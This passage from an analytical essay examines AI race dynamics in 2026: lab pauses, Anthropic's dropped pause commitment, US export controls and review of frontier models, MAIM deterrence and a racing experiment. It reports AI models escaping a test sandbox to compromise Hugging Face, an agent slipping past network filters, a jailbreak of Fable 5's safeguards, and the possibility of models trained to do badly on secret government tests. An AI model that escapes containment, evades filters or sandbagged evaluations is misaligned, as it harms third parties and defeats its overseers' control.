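OpenAI paused some of its work when it saw signs of danger. In July 2026 its models escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its strongest models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It resumed this work piece by piece as it added controls.

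On 7 August OpenAI decided that an unreleased model called Astra might have a "Critical" level of ability in cyber operations. The company's policy for managing severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development for a model at that level, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the most serious kind of alarm goes off, staff have 30 minutes to establish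 that it is false before they are expected to stop the work.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Together with what OpenAI called "great cost and delays" to its research, this is a substantial investment in safety.

The delay to Astra was short. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and announced stronger safeguards for its release. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

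A second failure led to another pause. On 20 September an AI agent that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's filters and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The wider pause lasted from around 25 September to 1 October. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds.

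The two pauses lasted about 20 days altogether, and both followed failures. They show that OpenAI will accept some delay to fix a known fault, but they were too short to show whether it would let a rival win, because the leading laboratories are months ahead of many of their followers.

A company interested only in profit might also have paused. Customers have little reason to trust a company whose models break into other firms' systems, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also risked losing staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without the August pause.

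Altman also wanted rivals to slow down, and Siddiqui reports that he discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September. But after OpenAI announced the second pause, Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted Trump's view that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

In November OpenAI proposed limits that all developers would share. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards worked before it built a model beyond an agreed level of ability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify the first level or the evidence needed to pass it. Without those details, competitors could all accept the proposal and still disagree about when a laboratory had to stop.

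### Anthropic's case for a place at the frontier

Anthropic's founders wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that they had believed AI might soon change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, but had not been confident that it would go well. Anthropic justifies building the technology anyway partly by arguing that safety researchers must work on the strongest models, because some dangerous behaviour may not appear in weaker ones.

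*The Checklist*, by an Anthropic researcher, argues that the company would lose most of its chance to contribute to safety if it ran short of computing power or failed in a major training run. It therefore describes staying close to the frontier as "perhaps our top priority" in the first stage of the company's work, subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding.

The argument depends heavily on those constraints. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's founding essay, Matuschak objected that the essay didn't discuss incentives. He argued that founders, investors and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that Anthropic needed to explain why it would resist. He also found no account of how the company's work would affect other laboratories.

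Anthropic promised to constrain its own development in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the policy set the protections required at each level of AI ability. Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. For example, it would have to secure a model against theft and misuse before the model could help people make biological weapons.

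### How Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in Shapero's (2026) *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

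A project that expects a careless rival to win can hold this view and still care only about safety. But the same argument could justify almost any risk as long as some competitor seemed worse, and Anthropic has a financial interest in believing that its competitors are worse.

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with published safety goals, regular risk reports and a process for outside review. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix of commitments about competitors. These measures let outsiders see more of the company's reasoning but leave the decision to Anthropic. The company revised the policy four more times by 8 July, about once every five weeks. Frequent revision can improve a policy but makes it less useful as a promise.

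In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". He still credited it for admitting this openly, which he considered more honest than quietly breaking the old rules just before a release.

In August the two companies seemed to switch roles. Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and OpenAI announced its own pause four days later. The break-ins by Anthropic's models had followed a mistake by staff, who gave the models internet access during tests. Anthropic's safeguards may have been better, but outsiders had to judge this mainly from what each company chose to publish.

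### Resignations and the November statement

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its former head of mission alignment and a former leader of its safety teams. They were among the people best placed to judge the company's approach to safety, but Axios gave no reasons for their departures, which could have had ordinary causes.

Two later resignations came with explicit criticism. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 per cent, but judged current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early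 October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*). The pauses support the second claim.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading laboratories. His advice and Anthropic's founding argument depend on opposite guesses about what such people achieve at those laboratories. A researcher who finds a fault and persuades managers to fix it makes the next model safer, but if managers overrule the researcher, the company still gains a skilled employee and a reputation for caution.

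On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

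The signatories included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its warnings without agreeing on which should change. Anthropic had said in August that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed. If its founding argument is correct, it can warn about a technology while building it without contradicting itself. The dispute is about whether having Anthropic in the race reduces the danger.

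### Higher standards or a faster race

The best evidence that such companies raise standards comes from the law. GovAI traces California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act partly to the kind of safety framework that Anthropic introduced in 2023. California's law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic could drop its own commitment to pause, but it can't exempt itself or its rivals from that law. However, these laws do not generally require a company to stop development when its safeguards fall behind, which was the most demanding part of Anthropic's original policy.

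In 2026 OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and another on AI-enabled biological threats, and called for mandatory national requirements. Companies that expected to evade every rule would have less reason to ask for rules, although rules can also protect established companies from newcomers.

The evidence that safety-focused companies speed up the race is more direct but harder to measure. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 both gave competitors as a reason for loosening their safety promises, and each is one of the other's strongest competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, two projects that cared only about safety would take every precaution, however close the race was. OpenAI and Anthropic don't behave that way, so either they don't trust their rivals, including each other, to be careful, or they want more than safety.

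Whether founding a careful laboratory reduces the risk of disaster depends on how its rival responds. Suppose a careless laboratory without serious competition would cause a disaster 30 per cent of the time. A careful one then enters, wins half the races and causes a disaster in 20 per cent of those. The overall risk falls to 25 per cent if the careless laboratory's risk stays at 30 per cent, but rises to 35 per cent if competition makes that laboratory hurry and raises its risk to 50 per cent. The careful laboratory's entry reduces the overall risk only if its rival's risk stays below 40 per cent.

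Nobody knows the real numbers, because nobody can observe the race that would have happened without Anthropic. But the calculation suggests that a careful laboratory does most good when it wins often, stays much safer than its rivals and gives them little reason to hurry. Dropping the pause commitment may have improved Anthropic's chances of winning while reducing its safety advantage and giving rivals more reason to hurry.

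### The dispute with the Department of War

AI companies can also limit harm by restricting what customers do with their models. But Hegseth's January 2026 strategy required contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It objected to such weapons partly because it did not think current models were reliable enough.

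In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted access. Desmarais reports that the administration then labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agents to stop using Claude. The label can also prevent military contractors from using a product in their work for the military. On 28 February OpenAI signed its own deal with the military. Altman said the agreement contained protections on surveillance and the use of force, although it accepted lawful use as the general standard.

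Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation the department had made under a separate law. The department had found another supplier almost four weeks before any court protected Anthropic.

The government argued, reasonably, that elected leaders rather than a company's executives should decide which lawful uses of force are acceptable, and that a commander can't depend on software if its supplier might object during an operation. Anthropic answered that a law written before AI could read millions of people's messages may permit surveillance that its drafters never imagined. A supplier's restriction can prevent such surveillance until lawmakers restrict it, but only if the buyer can't easily switch to another supplier.

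A safety-focused supplier sells a model that works reliably and resists tampering, which any army wants. It also sells a limit on what the army itself may do, which the buyer in this dispute treated as a defect. The buyer did not object to the model's abilities. Maven, the military's targeting system, reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran, which began on the day OpenAI signed its deal.

Anthropic's refusal may have changed who supplied the military more than what the military could do. If OpenAI's protections are as strong as the ones Anthropic wanted, the public lost little from the switch. If they are weaker, the refusal left the military with fewer restrictions than a compromise might have. If every leading laboratory had insisted on the same terms, the department would have had to accept them or use a weaker model.

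The refusal doesn't seem to have ruined Anthropic. Some users boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Claude, and Desmarais puts Anthropic's April valuation at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's military contract, signed in 2025, was worth at most $200 million. A smaller supplier that depended on military contracts would have found the same refusal much harder to afford.

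## How an early lead becomes control over later AI

Turchin's reason for expecting the winner to control other AI projects is that a takeover would show everyone how powerful narrow AI is. In 2026, without a takeover, the American government began influencing who could use the strongest American models after one company's model proved better than almost any human expert at finding security weaknesses. The government gained this control even though the company had the lead, and neither could give orders to developers in China.

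States have often taken charge of powerful technologies in this way. Leicht's *Locked Down* gives tanks, missiles, surveillance and supercomputers as examples. Extending that control to another country's projects is much harder.

### The means of control

A state with a lead in AI has several ways to influence what others build or use:

| Means | Example | Whom it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Denying chips | American limits on chip sales to China since 2022 | Foreign developers |
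| Restricting exports of models | The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 | Foreign users and staff |
| Reviewing or blocking releases | American review of new models before release | Domestic developers |
| Classifying findings | American secrecy about nuclear weapons since 1946 | Domestic researchers |
| Buying or absorbing developers | The American government's purchase of about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in 2025 | Mostly domestic companies |
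| Threatening rivals | Threats to sabotage a rival's data centres | Foreign states |

In an extreme form of absorption, the Soviet Union had imprisoned scientists work for the state in laboratories called *sharashkas*. No government is publicly known to have nationalised a leading AI developer.

These measures can serve different purposes. Suppose a state stops foreigners from using a model that is good at hacking power stations. The ban protects the state's lead, because rival armies lose a useful tool, and it prevents some misuse, because foreign criminals lose it too. But it doesn't make the model safer, since the model is still as likely to do something its owner never intended.

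### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 1949. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of bomb material and the plants that produced it, and made new information about weapon design secret from the start. The act also cut Britain off from the American program, although British scientists had helped to build the first bomb. Britain responded by building its own, which it tested in 1952.

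The government tried to control foreign projects by negotiation. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

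The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps. It would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb project while the Americans kept their weapons until they were satisfied with the system. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and arrange controls afterwards. The Americans feared that the Soviets would cheat once the American bombs were gone. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, so he may never have intended to accept any plan that would end it.

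Turchin suggests that a state able to win a nuclear war might not have to fight one, because it could force its rival to give in and accept inspections. The American nuclear monopoly didn't have that effect, partly because the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack.

The United States also failed to keep the Soviets from getting the uranium and bomb design they needed. It and Britain tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, much of it from the Belgian Congo. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed they lacked good ore. The Soviets found enough in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given them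 details of the plutonium bomb, and they copied it closely.

On 20 September 1949, the CIA still thought the Soviets would most likely have their first bomb in mid-1953, but they had tested one three weeks earlier.

### Claude Mythos and the June order

When Anthropic, a private company, announced its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, it chose which organisations could use it for defence rather than putting it on public sale. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* (2026), the company judged that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It gave the selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and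 the Linux Foundation among the first participants.

The American government soon gained a say in that choice. PPC Land (2026) reports that the European Commission had to seek American permission to access the model and study its risks. People familiar with the talks told CNBC that Washington opposed sharing the model widely with foreign governments because it wanted to remain the dominant AI power. If so, Washington was mainly protecting its lead, since the Commission was unlikely to use the model for crime.

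On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. An earlier draft had proposed a 90-day review of new models, but the administration shortened it after objections from industry. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a voluntary process:

1. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
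2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Turchin thought the NSA was the agency most likely to win a decisive lead in narrow AI. Companies built the leading models instead, but the order let the NSA's director decide which models it covered.

The review is best suited to preventing misuse, because trusted partners can repair their software before a powerful hacking tool goes on general sale. It is less suited to making AI safer, because it wouldn't cover a model that deceived its owners but was poor at hacking. A review shortly before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July. The order combines security with national advantage, describing American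 cybersecurity policy as strengthening "our global AI dominance".

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

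On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The department can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, without consulting the public first. It had used such letters to block sales of chips to China, but chips physically cross a border. When someone abroad asks a model a question, the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's computers. Whether the answer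 counts as an export is unsettled, according to the Harvard Law Review. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cover foreign remote access, which suggests that lawmakers doubted whether existing law did.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that Amazon's method let people operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If Anthropic was right, the ban did little to stop attackers, who could still use the other models. But it did deny defenders a useful tool, one of the objections in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

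There are other reasons to doubt that misuse was the only concern. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Hegseth, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, publicly celebrated the ban. But a government that had just heard about a possible attack might act quickly against one model before checking the others.

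The government's ban did lead Anthropic to invest in a new safeguard, even though the company considered the fault minor. It trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the method that Amazon had found. Anthropic reported that the classifier worked in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5. The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to the letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day.

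The government kept some of its new influence. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with tests, and computing power. Some of Anthropic's resources now serve the government's priorities, though this falls well short of the government absorbing the company.

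### Why critics call it licensing

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available on 26 June, but at the government's request it limited the first release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The administration allowed a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI cooperated but objected to making the process permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

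The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that AI companies now need permission in practice to release a product, as they would under a licensing system, because the ban on Anthropic's models showed what could happen to a company that refused a request. Conservative analysts made similar arguments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary system of approval, and AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* uses the term "ad hoc licensing regime".

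The government rejects this description. The June order bars the use of its review provisions to create a mandatory licence, and a White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The president would have needed existing legal authority or a new law to require a licence, according to Just Security. A company can therefore refuse a review without breaking the order, but it can't be sure the government won't use export controls against it afterwards.

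Outsiders can't check how the review works because the government hasn't published the framework. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials discussed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to release it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) still asked which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other governments. The Information reported in November that the administration still refused to release the framework.

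The government has good reason to keep some of the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the review, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worried the government most. Neither is a reason to hide how long a review takes or how a company can appeal. Without public rules on both, the government could use its review power to stop a dangerous release, punish a critic or favour a competitor.

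The reviewers also need enough expertise to judge a model. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said the government had not hired the experts it needed and called its approvals "almost vibes-based", as quoted by PYMNTS. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process that Congress has set out in law.

### Secrecy and the cryptography findings

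On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers reporting results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind lattice codes, and the others support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the main American standards. The group expected the attack to improve but advised people to keep moving to the new codes. On 3 December NIST, the American standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards.

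Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret their other findings, which concern cryptography now in use. In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), on the news site Digg, summarises the story. In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

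Secrecy gives organisations time to replace weak cryptography before criminals learn how to break it. It could also preserve an intelligence lead, because the NSA both protects American communications and reads foreign ones. If only the NSA knew about a weakness, it could warn American agencies to change their systems while still reading the messages of governments that hadn't changed theirs. Outsiders can't tell from the reported request which purpose mattered more.

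A reader who had worked in cryptography commented under Turchin's article that the NSA had discouraged researchers from publishing mathematics it already used in secret. This is one person's account, but the American government openly restricted strong cryptography in the 1990s. It protected its intelligence lead by limiting most exported software to short encryption keys, which were easier to break. It relaxed these rules in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys. This put ordinary users at risk, because attackers could trick a browser into using a weak key and then break it.

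In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a foreign laboratory would find the same weakness in a year, and replacing the affected systems takes three years, a pause in American research would not close the two-year gap. It could widen the gap if researchers also stopped looking for better replacements. A short pause makes more sense if the work is producing new attacks faster than anyone can repair the damage.

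### Chip controls and China's draft rules

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chips are easier to control than uranium was, because only a few companies can make the best ones. But the United States has loosened the limits several times, and smugglers have evaded them. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

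Even effective limits may only delay a rival. If they cut its computing power to a fifth of what it would otherwise have been, and that power still grew 2.5-fold a year, the rival would reach any given level of computing power about 21 months late. The delay would be longer if the limits also slowed that growth, and shorter if the rival learned to make its own chips.

On 16 October China proposed its own controls, on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft, which differs from the American measures in several ways:

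| | American chip controls | American order of June 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Advanced chips and chip-making machines | Foreign access to two Anthropic models | 23 technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters |
| Use of a model over the internet | Not covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Technology already public | Not covered | Not covered | Exempt |

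China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. But the draft exempts technology that open releases have already made public, which fits that aim poorly. Users can try to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a government worried mainly about misuse would probably pay more attention to open releases. Under the draft, Chinese companies could keep gaining users abroad while the government controlled the transfer of restricted technology they hadn't published. That looks more like protecting a lead, or at least a national industry, than preventing misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk notes in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

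The American chip controls also protect a lead more directly than they prevent misuse. They slow a Chinese hospital's AI project as well as a military one, and criminals can still rent or download models trained by others. The controls do not require anyone to make AI safer. A laboratory short of chips might delay a dangerous model, but it might also cut its safety research to keep up.

### How rivals may respond

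Friendly countries may build their own AI if they can't rely on American models. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the June ban a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for the European Union to secure its own supply. Their position resembles Britain's in 1946, although the ban lasted less than three weeks. RANE also warned that American limits could help Chinese companies win foreign customers.

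A rival that feared permanent domination might go further and attack. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to sole control of a superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and could eventually bomb its data centres. The three hoped the threat would deter every state from trying.

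If this worked, a leader could not turn its advantage into control of everyone else's AI, which is the last step in Turchin's argument. But a state would have to decide when a rival was close enough to success to justify an attack. Suppose the rival's success would do the state 100 units of harm, retaliation for an attack would do it 20, and an attack would always stop the rival. The state should attack once it thought the rival had more than a 20 per cent chance of success. If attacks worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 40 per cent. A state that estimated the chance at 45 per cent when it was really 10 would start a conflict that the real risk did not justify.

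Such mistakes are likely. The CIA misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by almost four years, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Critics at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but MAIM requires states to strike before they suffer any harm. It also gives each state a reason to hide its data centres or spread them out, which would make its rivals' estimates worse. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, adds that competition between states could itself lead them to risk losing control of AI.

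Nuclear weapons already limit what a state that leads in AI can do to a nuclear-armed rival. In an interview by Rodriguez, the researcher Sam Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita argue that seeking dominance over such a rival would be a huge gamble, even for a state whose AI let it destroy 95 per cent of the rival's weapons. If the rival had 600 warheads, 30 would survive. Winter-Levy also says nuclear deterrence doesn't prevent every kind of coercion, so the leading state could still try to control a rival's AI by denying it chips or sabotaging its computers.

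Fear of a disarming attack could be dangerous even if no state could carry one out. Rendall and colleagues describe worries that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or provide a perfect missile defence. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts. But a government that believed its weapons were vulnerable might fire early in a crisis, or let a machine decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which automated part of the decision to retaliate, is a precedent.

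Rivals may accept some controls that don't threaten their own AI projects. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a defence of the MAIM proposal, distinguishes between keeping chips from terrorists and keeping them from powerful states. China and the United States both have reason to keep chips from terrorists, because a terrorist group might ignore threats that would deter a government. The two countries could share records of where large numbers of chips go without giving each other a veto over their AI.

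## Whether being ahead makes an actor safer

An actor that is far enough ahead can take time over safety and still win. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, the leader's safety rises with its lead, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader pauses once it has moved far enough ahead of safety research. A laboratory with a year's lead could spend six months on extra tests, and it would have good reason to, because a serious accident might end its lead.

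Turchin expected the opposite, because winning doesn't change the winner's goals. A winner also has no close rival whose safer product might expose the winner's faults. And winning can make bad methods look good. If a laboratory skips the safety tests on ten models, and each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, it has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding disaster with all ten. Its managers could easily conclude that the tests were unnecessary.

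An actor that is ahead may also feel less secure than it is. In his strategy for the American military, Hegseth claims a lead in AI but still puts speed first.

### An experiment with a simple race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran an online race between pairs of strangers, which they describe in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

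At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version. For example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds and won the 60 per cent version had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

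In the 90 per cent version, players often chose Unsafe, even though they would have done much better if both had chosen Safe. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points, while two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 7.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected players' general taste for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to affect how they raced. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about equally often at 60 and 90 per cent. The researchers later added a 10 per cent version, in which players seem to have taken somewhat more risks. One caption in the paper gives the opposite result, but the test statistics and discussion are consistent with more risk-taking at 10 per cent.

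The other findings are exploratory. The researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed, so they are more likely to be flukes. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the rival had chosen Unsafe in the round before. For a player who had just chosen Safe and held an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607). That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent.

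Some of this may reflect differences in how reckless pairs were throughout, rather than a reaction to the rival. In a second analysis that allowed for such differences, the effect of the rival's choice was about half as large and fell just short of statistical significance.

The evidence on leaders is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent, enough to reduce a 50 per cent chance to 43 per cent. This result was barely significant, and not significant at all when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. But when the leader had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the coefficients imply that each extra step of lead raised the odds of another Unsafe choice by nearly 20 per cent, although the paper doesn't test that combined figure separately. Careful leaders may have become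 more careful as their lead grew, while reckless ones kept taking risks, perhaps because success seemed to confirm their methods.

### What the experiment leaves open

Under these rules, the player in front was always the one who had chosen Unsafe more often, because that was the only way to go faster. An AI company can also lead because it has better researchers or more chips, and such a company may not behave like one that got ahead by cutting corners.

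The rules gave leaders an extra reason to be careful. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up risked nothing by choosing Unsafe, whereas real followers can have accidents too.

Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population in which people copied strategies that earned more. When earnings had a strong influence, always choosing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent. At 90 per cent, starting with Safe and then copying the rival's last move did best. But the version of the simulation that best matched the real players gave earnings only a weak influence, so the simulation only modestly supports the idea that players were following these strategies.

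The same paper reviews earlier contest experiments, which had somewhat similar results. People often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. The results also varied with the rules, players' standing and whether they had won before. Few of these experiments involved a repeated race in which dangers built up over time.

The experiment can't settle whether motives matter, because every player had the same one, to earn points. Nobody represented a country or had customers to keep, losing didn't put anyone under the winner's power, and a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. The results suggest that race position can affect people with identical goals, but not that position matters more than goals. To compare the two, researchers would have to vary both, for example by randomly giving some players a head start and telling some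 that a setback would also cost a stranger money. If players with a head start took fewer risks even when only the stranger would lose money, that would be good evidence that being ahead makes people more cautious.

### Nuclear weapons under an American lead

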